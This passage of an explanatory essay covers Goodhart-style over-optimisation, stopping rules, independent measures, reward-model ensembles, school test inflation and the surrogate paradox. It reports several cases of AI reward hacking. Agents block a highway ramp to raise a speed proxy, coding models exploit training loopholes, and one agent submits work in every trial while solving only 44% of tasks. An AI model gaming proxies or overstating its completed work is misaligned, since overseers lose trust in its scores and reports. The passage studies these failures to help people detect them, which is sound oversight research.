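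Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true utility changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If so, an overseer who had seen it rise and then fall could be sure that it would not rise again. But they state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true utility, and it does not hold that generally. Suppose that in the five-answer example b and e are each worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. True utility then rises from about 0.3 to 0.40 at n = 2, falls to 0.11 at n = 16 and rises to 0.72 at n = 256. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true utility changes direction at most once when the answers are ordered by proxy score, but an overseer would need to know a good deal about true utility to be sure of that.

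HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak, looks for the point where slightly more optimisation would neither raise nor lower true utility. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge as a main limitation. With such a set, the method can help even if the proxy is nearly always right. In one test, the proxy was accurate except on the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant worse answers. A softer selection rule tuned with HedgeTune gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, starting from around 50 samples.

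### Sudden falls

A fitted curve is useful only if the future resembles the data it was fitted to. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: traffic control, Covid policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. It varied the agents' capabilities, mostly by changing the size of their neural networks. With five of the proxies, more capable agents got lower true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward fell suddenly at a threshold where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

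In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. With ten cars, for example, if the tenth merges at 20 metres per second and slows the other nine to 25, the average is 24.5. If it stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 27, but the tenth driver never completes the commute.

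Extrapolation misses such a fall because the earlier data come from a different strategy. No small network blocked the ramp, so their results show only how well merging works as agents get better at it. A developer who has used a proxy safely with one model therefore can't assume it will be safe with a larger one.

At these thresholds the proxy rises rapidly while the true reward drops, so an unexpected jump in the proxy is a good reason to look at what the system is doing. It isn't proof of harm, because a real breakthrough would also make the proxy jump.

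Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. Their detectors measured how differently an agent acted from one that humans had judged acceptable, given the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the Covid task. Another scored 88.1% on the Covid task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. All three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, and each test set had only 10 to 23 agents. Unusual behaviour is evidence of harm only if the harmful strategies are the unusual ones, and a better strategy is also unusual at first.

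Forecasts do better when researchers already know what kind of failure to expect. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models learned to write code and could exploit one of two known loopholes. It defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. Onset varied widely between training set-ups and even between repeated runs of the same set-up. A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner.

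Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted when hacking would take over in a larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. They also used it to choose an order of training problems that delayed onset by 96.6%. But the simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacking, so it would give no warning of a trick that the detector can't recognise.

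It can be hard to tell when hacking began, even after the fact. In experiments where a language model scores answers against a rubric, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset by comparing the biased score with a clean one and looking for shortcuts in the answers. Because people can't reproducibly read the onset off noisy curves by eye, it applies twelve pairs of thresholds and takes the most common result. Onset times differed substantially between kinds of bias, so a safe stopping time for one bias is a poor guide for another.

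### Stopping early with a bound on the proxy's error

An overseer who knows how far the proxy can differ from the goal doesn't need to know the shape of the curve. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this to derive a stopping rule for agents in small simulated worlds.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each behaviour is a point in space, and all the possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and the agent earns more of it as its behaviour moves further in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction measures the mismatch between them.

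An agent that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true utility if the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. Once the agent reaches a side of the solid, it can raise the proxy further only by sliding along that side, and this new direction may lower true utility. After each bend in the path, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the overseer can measure this slowdown.

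The overseer supplies θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true goal. The agent should stop when the proxy's rise per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the rate it would have if the agent moved straight in the proxy's direction. The path then points more than 90° − θ away from that direction, so at least one goal within θ of the proxy would get worse if the agent went on.

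The same rule works for the recommendation system, although its resource limit is curved. The proxy there adds up two features, revenue and engagement quality, while true utility adds up four. The angle between (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 45°. On the route that raises the two measured features together, this is what happens when the overseer supplies different angles:

| Largest angle assumed | Where the rule stops | Proxy | True utility |
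|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 45° (correct) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| 30° | (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54) | 12.25 | 19.32 |
| 15° | (6.83, 6.83, 1.83, 1.83) | 13.66 | 17.32 |
| 0° | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

With the correct angle, the rule stops at the best feasible state, partly by luck. The rule guards against the worst goal within the angle, which for this route happens to be the true goal. If diversity and well-being had been worth nothing, stopping at the same place would have given up 4.14 points of true utility, and the overseer would have seen the same proxy record.

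Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on many small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. With a correct angle, the rule prevented every fall. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule therefore makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

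If the angle supplied to the stopping rule is too small, the agent can, in the worst case, do as much damage as it would without the rule. In large systems, measuring how often an agent takes each action in each situation can also take a lot of resources and be imprecise.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or directly from a labour-intensive evaluation such as expert judgement. For the department, direct estimation would mean asking outside scholars to judge some papers before relying on the publication count to decide when to stop.

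## Compare with measures that are not being optimised

To find out how far a proxy has drifted from the goal, an overseer needs to compare it with something else, ideally an *independent measure*, which is a measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising and that no AI system trains on. The department could ask outside scholars to rate a few of its papers each year and keep the ratings out of promotion decisions. A school system could give a sample of pupils a second test that has no consequences for their school.

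### What a gap shows

In the five-answer example, the proxy rises from 0.78 to 0.93 between n = 8 and n = 64 whether the rarest answers are excellent or nearly worthless. True utility rises by 0.11 if they are excellent and falls by 0.33 if they are nearly worthless. Suppose the developers also pay people to rate a sample of the answers, and the raters score every answer 0.2 too high. Their average rating still changes by the same amount as true utility, because a constant error cancels out when you compare two averages. An independent measure can therefore be quite inaccurate and still show whether true utility is rising or falling, as long as its errors don't change during the optimisation.

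Random error is more of a problem. Suppose the measured change has a standard error of 0.2, and the overseer starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, a measured fall of 0.3 raises the probability of the first world from 50% to about 89%. A measured fall of 0.1 leaves it at about 47%, because that result is roughly halfway between the changes expected in the two worlds.

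If the proxy rises a lot and the independent measure rises only a little, the proxy exaggerates the gain, but true utility may still have risen. Wahi treats a rising proxy together with a falling independent score as the warning sign of over-optimisation. He also points out that the size of the gap between the two scores depends on the units, so developers should report both scores as well as the gap, and compare the current gap with the gap before optimisation began.

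Two measures can also rise together while true utility falls, if both leave out the same thing. For example, a school's scores on two different mathematics tests can both rise after it stops teaching history.

### New cases, another evaluator and no rewards

An independent measure should use new cases, because people and AI systems can learn the old ones. But new cases may not be enough. In Education Week (2008), the testing researcher Daniel Koretz argued that teachers can inflate scores whenever the content, format or scoring of the next test is predictable. A class that has practised one kind of graph question for months will do well on a new question of that kind, but may be no better at reading graphs.

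A measure also depends on who chooses the cases it covers. Suppose a fish stock shrinks from 100 areas of sea to 20, but each of those 20 has as many fish as before. Trawlers go where the fish are, so they still catch as much per hour. If a research ship samples the original 100 areas at random, its average catch falls by 80%.

*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) describes how catch rates for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador increased while the stock declined. Research surveys indicated a smaller stock than the commercial catch rates did, but official assessments during the 1980s gave the catch rates substantial weight and overestimated how many cod were left. Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

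New cases don't help if the evaluator makes the same mistakes on them. If developers generate fresh answers and score them with the reward model they trained against, long, empty answers will score as well as before. A different evaluator can reveal this error if it doesn't misjudge the same answers.

Finally, the measure should carry no rewards. Outside scholars might be very good judges of the department's papers today, but if their ratings start to decide promotions, staff will write for those scholars. Ho and Polikoff (2025) argue in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that evidence of a school test's validity, when researchers gather it with little at stake, does not show that the test remains valid once schools answer for the results.

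Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it prefers the better of two answers on a fixed set of examples. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, then optimised a language model against the proxies. Accuracy on the fixed examples predicted how well the optimised model performed, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

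How well accuracy predicted also depended on which examples the developers used. For reinforcement learning, it predicted more when the preferred answers in the test pairs were among the best available, probably because strong optimisation pushes the model towards such answers. For best-of-n, which applies weaker pressure, middling answers were more informative. A check on ordinary answers may therefore miss the errors that matter after optimisation.

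### School tests in Texas and Kentucky

American school testing offers an unusually good comparison, because states attach consequences to their own tests while the federal government runs a separate one, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a sample of pupils in each state. It now reports on some large urban districts, but it publishes no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a school has little to gain from preparing for it.

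In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass the state's test, the TAAS, to graduate, and the scores affected how the state assessed teachers. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, expressing both in standard deviations because the two tests have different scales.

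Here are the gains in fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998:

| Pupils | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Black and Hispanic | up to 0.49 | 0.15 (all students of colour) |

Reading scores on NAEP rose about as much nationally as in Texas, so most of the Texas gain may not have been specific to Texas. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, depending on the group. This was substantially more than the national gain, but their gains on the state test were even larger. The mathematics comparison is weaker because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the state figures cover 1994 to 1998.

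The gap between white and black pupils even moved in opposite directions on the two tests, widening slightly on NAEP and shrinking on the state test. By 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that some pupils may have reached the top score on the state test, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. But a ceiling on scores would also hold down the gains on the state test, so it can't explain why those gains were so large.

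They did not establish the cause, but their most plausible explanation is that schools spent a lot of time preparing specifically for the state test. The state published the questions after each sitting and wrote new ones every year, but the tests were similar from year to year.

This is strong evidence that the state test overstated the gains, but weak evidence that anything got worse, since the NAEP scores rose too. However, test preparation often takes time from other subjects, as Klein and colleagues note, and neither test would show that loss.

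Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* reports something closer to a real fall. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of students who passed all three parts of the state's exit test rose by 20%, while the share who passed all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This may not mean that students were learning less, because the mix of students taking the readiness test may have changed. If more students with weaker preparation began to take it, the pass rate would fall even if nobody's education had got worse.

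Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, but schools' average scores on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with their average scores on another mathematics test. The researchers warned that the 20 schools might be unusual, which is probably true. In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence used data on all eligible pupils and found moderate to high correlations between the state test and another standard test, both for individual pupils and for schools.

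That reply covers the 20 schools but not the gains. Suppose coaching adds 0.3 standard deviations to every pupil's score on the state test. The state test's correlation with any other test stays the same, because the order of the pupils and the distances between their scores haven't changed. A measure can therefore rank people correctly without showing whether they have improved over time, and a stopping rule depends on knowing whether they have improved.

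Kentucky's test, KIRIS, relied heavily on written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice, and the state rewarded schools whose scores improved. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron examined whether the large gains were real. Koretz later counted KIRIS among the most serious cases of score inflation that researchers had found. Teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* credited the first gains more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better learning. So scores can be inflated even on a richer test that closely follows the curriculum.

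### How much noise is in the comparison

The gaps in these cases were much larger than average. The most recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), examined trends on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and the many cases in which a state had changed its test. On average, the state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress over two years than NAEP did.

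A single state would struggle to detect average inflation of that size. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in a state for each grade and subject. If these were a simple random sample, the standard error of a change between two years would be √(2/1,750), or about 0.034 standard deviations, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.07. The real margin is wider because NAEP samples pupils by school, and pupils in the same school resemble each other.

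If the gap grew by 0.05 every two years, it would reach 0.20 after eight, while the margin of error on a comparison of the first year with the last would still be about 0.07. Waiting therefore makes the gap easier to detect. Pooling many comparisons also helps, which is how reardon and colleagues could estimate the average. An overseer who has to decide this year can do neither. reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends is real, and the rest is error.

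The state test is biased but has little noise, while NAEP is nearly unbiased but noisy. They find that the best estimate of progress combines the two. In some cases, a suitably adjusted estimate from the state test alone predicts the true NAEP trend better than the NAEP result itself. The adjustment requires a record of how the two have differed before, so it would be risky if schools had just found a new way to raise their state test scores.

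### From activity to outcome

Often no single independent measure exists, but there are several measures, some closer to the goal than others. For software, one can count the code people write, the versions they release and the copies users download. People usually base rewards on the early measures in such a chain, because these respond quickly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same team, each release would now take about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

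A manager who tracked coding activity would see a dramatic increase that might not appear in downloads at all. That gap would not be enough to conclude that the software had got worse, because releases may have become larger, reviewers may be unable to keep up with the extra code, or people may not need more software. Downloads may also take longer to respond than the study lasted. The point where the increase stops mainly shows where to look. In this example, someone should find out what happens to the extra code between writing and release.

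AI systems can produce the same pattern in a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a test of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, so counting submissions would have given it a perfect score, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of trials.

Measures further along the chain are usually closer to what people care about, but they arrive later and depend on more things besides the optimisation. An overseer does best to check at each link whether a gain in one measure has led to a gain in the next. For the department, this means checking whether more drafts led to more papers, whether more papers led to more readers, and whether those readers found anything they could use.

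### When the independent measure is at fault

Two measures can also diverge because the independent one is faulty. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a low-stakes test, rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics questioned the gain because the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the test. Excluding more pupils who would have scored poorly raises the average even if no pupil reads better. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher used the state's own high-stakes reading test to check the gain. The researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

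SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI coding ability, had worse flaws. It consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and a system passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

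Faulty tests lower a good system's score, while prior exposure raises any system's score. A model that has memorised the original repair can also pass a test that unfairly rejects every other correct one. If no honest solution passed on those 82 problems, a perfect system that had never seen them would score about 84%, and one that had memorised the repairs could score higher. A developer who used the benchmark to check a reward model might then see the benchmark level off while the reward kept rising, and wrongly blame the reward.

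Jarmak lists three conditions a coding score must meet to support a claim about ability: the test problems must resemble the real work, the system must not have already seen the solutions, and the checker must reject wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified shows that the checker must also accept correct ones. When two measures disagree, the quickest way to find out which is wrong is often to have someone read the cases where they disagree most.

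### Several reward models, one blind spot

Developers rarely have a good independent measure for every output, but they can train several reward models and check whether their scores agree. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score lower on the others.

Take answers c and e from the first world, where c is really worth 0.90 and e only 0.10. Suppose five reward models all give c a score of 0.80. Four of them are fooled by e and give it 1.00, while the fifth gives it 0.10. Developers can combine the five scores in several ways:

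| How to combine the scores | c | e | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.82 | e |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.80 | 0.76 | c |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.10 | c |

Averaging the scores lets the four mistaken models outweigh the fifth. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer, but it can also reject good answers that one model underrates. Subtracting some of the variance from the average is a compromise that penalises answers whose scores differ between models.

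Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues, but in one version they reversed 25% of the gold model's judgements, because human raters disagree about as often. With best-of-n, both cautious methods prevented any visible decline in the gold score, even with 12,500 samples. Averaging did not prevent it when the judgements were noisy.

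With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty stopped it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop the decline, and it reduced performance considerably.

The five reward models in this experiment were not fully independent, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and in the random starting values of one small part of each model. Anything that could not be learned from the data was therefore likely to be missing from all five.

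Suppose each of five reward models has a 20% chance of overrating long, empty answers. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the fault comes from their shared data, the probability is still 20%, and training fifty more reward models on the same data would not reduce it. The five models would also agree, so the penalty for disagreement would not lower the scores of these answers.

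*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Combining reward models that had differed since pretraining worked better than combining ones that differed only in their final training. But even the more diverse combinations did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the reward models made similar errors.

Disagreement between reward models is therefore a useful warning sign, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The same is true of two referees who trained in the same laboratory. Before counting several opinions as separate evidence, an overseer should ask what they have in common.

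### How independent measures wear out

A useful independent measure tends to lose its independence, because once people trust it, they start using it to make decisions. Campbell's warning about indicators then applies to it as well. This can happen without anyone cheating. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) cites a model of academic science in which no scientist changes how they work to get ahead, but careless methods still spread because they produce more papers and the laboratories that publish most pass on their methods.

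Selection can wear out a test even if nobody studies for it. Suppose developers compare several AI systems on a test of 500 questions, every system really has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and their lucky and unlucky answers are unrelated. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points. The more systems the developers compare, the luckier the winner will be:

| Systems compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected score on a fresh test |
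|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 70% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 70% |

This form of wear slows as the number of systems grows. Learning from each result is much more damaging. Suppose someone who knows nothing about 500 yes-or-no questions hands in 101 random answer sheets and learns only the total score of each. They reverse all the answers on any sheet that got fewer than half right, then answer each question by majority vote among the 101 corrected sheets. Their expected score is now about 64%, although they never saw a correct answer and would still get 50% on a fresh test. A team that adjusts its system a little after every evaluation does something similar, usually without meaning to.

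Neth's stopping rule carries the same risk. An overseer who stops when the independent measure falls, chooses a new proxy and starts again is using that measure to select proxies. After enough rounds, some of the remaining proxies will score well on the independent measure without serving true utility, and the overseer will need another independent measure to identify them.

A *frozen test set* slows this down. Before optimisation begins, developers set aside some cases that they will not train on, adjust their system to or publish. They use an ordinary test set for everyday decisions and the frozen one only for important decisions. Testing one system, chosen in advance, on the frozen set once gives an unbiased score. If developers use the set to choose among ten finalists, the 3-point advantage from the table returns, and they need a second frozen set to measure how good the winner is. Recording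 every use also helps, as does announcing only whether a system passed, since an exact score reveals more about the questions.

NAEP's design protects it in similar ways. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and outsiders choose the schools. There are no scores for individual schools, so nobody can reward a school for its result. Klein and colleagues recommended that states similarly use one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another, run by a third party on a sample, for decisions about teachers and schools.

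No test set can stay frozen forever. Its questions may leak into training data, and the work it represents may change until a good score no longer means much. Replacing the test solves both problems but breaks the record that a stopping rule depends on to detect a decline. American states replace or change their tests so often that reardon and colleagues could treat scores as comparable from start to finish in only 64% of the two-year state trends they considered. The overseer can avoid this break by using the old and new tests side by side at least once before retiring the old one. If the same pupils score 0.1 standard deviations higher on the new test, the overseer can allow for that difference the following year instead of mistaking it for progress.

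## Allow for effects that arrive late

Even an overseer who knew exactly how good things are today could make serious mistakes if the effects of optimisation take time to appear. Suppose an organisation takes one more step towards its target every week. Each step adds 1 to true utility immediately and subtracts 1.5 ten weeks later. Every step therefore lowers true utility by 0.5 overall, but the first loss doesn't arrive until week 11. True utility rises by 1 a week, peaks at 10 in week 10, and then falls by 0.5 a week, because each new gain of 1 coincides with a delayed loss of 1.5.

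| Last step taken in | True utility that week | True utility once all the costs have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Week 5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Week 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Week 11 | 9.5 | −5.5 |
| Week 14 | 8 | −7 |

An overseer who stops in week 14, when true utility is 8, ends at −7 despite seeming to have kept most of the gain, because ten losses of 1.5 each have yet to arrive. Reacting faster hardly helps. An overseer who stops at the first fall, in week 11, ends at −5.5, and even one who somehow stops at the peak ends at −5, so the best choice was never to start.

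Stopping also looks like a mistake at first. In week 14, true utility is falling by 0.5 a week. After the stop, the gains end but the delayed harms continue, so it falls by 1.5 a week. An overseer who doesn't know about the delay may conclude that stopping caused the damage and start again.

Delay can also make the stopping rule end a programme too early. If each step lowers utility by 1 now and raises it by 1.5 ten weeks later, the rule ends the programme in its first week. Similarly, a department that gives its staff a term to learn a new method will publish less that term, however useful the method is.

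One could define true utility to include harm that is already on its way. It would then fall by 0.5 at the first step, and the rule would work. But the overseer would have to forecast true utility in this sense, because nobody can observe it by looking at the present.

The simplest protection is to go slowly. An overseer who knows that every effect arrives within ten weeks can take one step, wait ten weeks and lose only 0.5. The department can't wait long enough to see whether its papers last, so it needs something it can measure sooner.

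### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. The department might use citations in a paper's first two years to predict its lasting influence. Drug regulators use surrogates too, because waiting to see how many patients die can take years. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two American examples. Regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later it turned out to reduce cardiovascular deaths as well. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

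A worse result is possible. The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose that 2% of heart patients die if their rhythm disorder is suppressed and 6% die if it isn't. A new drug raises the share of patients with a suppressed disorder from 30% to 80%, but it also has a toxic effect that kills 4% of patients:

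| | Disorder suppressed | Deaths predicted from suppression | Deaths from toxicity | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 30% | 4.8% | 0 | 4.8% |
| With the drug | 80% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

In this example, suppression saves lives and the drug achieves it, which should reduce deaths by 2 percentage points. If the drug's toxic effects raise deaths by more than 2 points, it increases deaths overall, but heart-rhythm recordings would show only the improvement.

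### The heart-drug trial

Doctors in the 1980s faced this problem with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were a known risk factor for sudden death in heart attack survivors, but nobody knew whether treating the rhythm disorder with drugs reduced that risk (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this for three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

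According to the trial record published by the software company Veeva, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients at random in June 1987. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving a drug and who a placebo. Before assigning anyone, the doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient, and they admitted to the comparison only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. So, judged by the surrogate, treatment had already worked in every patient in the comparison.

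In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final figures, after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The difference in death rates is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.2. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the minor rhythm disturbances that doctors could count, but more than doubled deaths from the major ones they wanted to prevent.

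A doctor who monitored only extra beats would have thought the treatment was working. Monitoring deaths among treated patients might not have revealed the harm either, because some people die in the year after a heart attack anyway, and a death rate of 8.3% looks alarming only beside the 3.5% in the placebo group. The investigators didn't assume that the third drug, moricizine, was harmful too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued testing it and changed the rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia.

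### Harm without a toxic effect

A toxic side effect isn't necessary for the paradox. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example in which a heart drug affects survival only through the rhythm disorder. Patients differ in a trait that nobody has measured:

| | Patients with the trait (70%) | Patients without it (30%) |
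|---|---|---|
| Disorder suppressed, without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Disorder suppressed, with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival if the disorder is suppressed | 99% | 98% |
| Survival if it is not suppressed | 98% | 0% |

The drug raises the share of patients whose disorder is suppressed from 31% to 93%. Survival would be 30 points higher if doctors suppressed the disorder in everyone than if they suppressed it in no one. But the drug achieves nearly all its suppression in patients who hardly need it, and some patients who die without suppression lose it. Overall survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

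Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. It makes treated and untreated patients alike on average, but it doesn't make patients with a suppressed disorder like those without. Similarly, a mentoring scheme in the department might raise early citations by helping people whose work would have lasted anyway, while taking time from the few whose best work depends on being left alone.

### Three conditions that rule the paradox out

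Parast, Cai and Tian proved that the paradox cannot occur if three conditions hold. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) restates these conditions. Let S be the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. The superscript is 1 for people who receive the treatment, 0 for people who don't, and a for either group.

| Condition | In symbols | Data needed to check it |
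|---|---|---|
| In each group, people with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome | P(Yᵃ > y given Sᵃ = s) increases with s | Surrogate and outcome |
| For every level of the surrogate, at least as many treated as untreated people exceed it | P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) | Surrogate only |
| Among people with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated | P(Y¹ > y given S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y given S⁰ = s) | Surrogate and outcome |

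We can show that these conditions are enough by turning the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we raise the untreated group's surrogate values to those of the treated group. Outcomes improve or stay the same, because higher surrogate values go with better outcomes. Then we replace each person's outcome with that of a treated person who has the same surrogate value. By the last condition, this doesn't make outcomes worse either, so the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated one.

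The last condition fails in both heart-drug examples. Among patients whose disorder is suppressed, 6% of those who take the toxic drug die, compared with 2% of those who take nothing. In the hidden-trait example, the condition fails among patients whose disorder is *not* suppressed. About 97% of them survive without the drug but only 10% survive with it, because most patients whose disorder remains unsuppressed on the drug are those who depend on suppression.

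In a new study, an overseer can immediately check the condition on surrogate levels. The other two conditions involve the outcome, so the overseer can check them only in an earlier study that ran long enough to measure it. Hsiao and colleagues point out that relying on that earlier check means assuming the surrogate and the outcome are related in exactly the same way in both studies. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a treatment can fail them and still do good.

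This is a serious limitation for anyone who is optimising, because the treatment keeps changing. Suppose the department finds that, among papers with equal early citations, those written under its new promotion rule last as well as older ones. That is evidence about the ways staff have raised early citations so far. If staff agree next year to cite each other's papers, the check no longer applies.

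Yin and colleagues offer a test that an overseer can apply before the new outcomes arrive. It requires the effect of the surrogate on the outcome to exceed a threshold, since it isn't enough for that effect to be positive. Their basic version covers treatments that work only through a surrogate with two values, such as suppressed or not. The threshold is the smaller of two sums:

- twice the share of untreated people with a good surrogate and a good outcome, plus the share with a bad surrogate and a bad outcome;
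- the share of treated people with a bad surrogate, plus the share of untreated people with a good surrogate and a good outcome.

In the hidden-trait example, these sums are 0.62 and 0.37. The effect of suppression on survival is only 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out harm. The test uses outcomes only from untreated people, which an earlier study can often supply. But the overseer also has to know how much the surrogate *causes* the outcome to improve, which a correlation alone doesn't show.

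When many past trials exist, an overseer can check a surrogate more directly by comparing, trial by trial, the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. This tests whether the surrogate predicts which treatments will work, which is what the overseer needs to know. Hughes and colleagues distinguish such surrogates from those that predict which individuals will do well. Even an early reading of the outcome itself may predict later treatment effects only moderately well. In data on an eye disease, split by treatment centre, effects at six months explained 55% or 68% of the variation in effects at twelve months, depending on the method, with wide margins of error.

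### How large a departure would reverse the conclusion

An overseer who has only one earlier study can't verify that its results carry over to a new situation, but they can calculate how much the new situation would have to differ for an apparent improvement to be a real loss. In the toxic-drug example, the predicted gain was 2 percentage points, so the conclusion reverses if the true effect is more than 2 points worse than predicted. Whether that is plausible depends on what else doctors know about the drug.

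Hsiao and colleagues turn this question into a procedure:

1. Use the earlier study to estimate two curves, which give the expected outcome at each surrogate value with and without the treatment.
2. Bend both curves at random, by amounts that the analyst considers plausible.
3. Apply the bent curves to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and count how often the effect is harmful.

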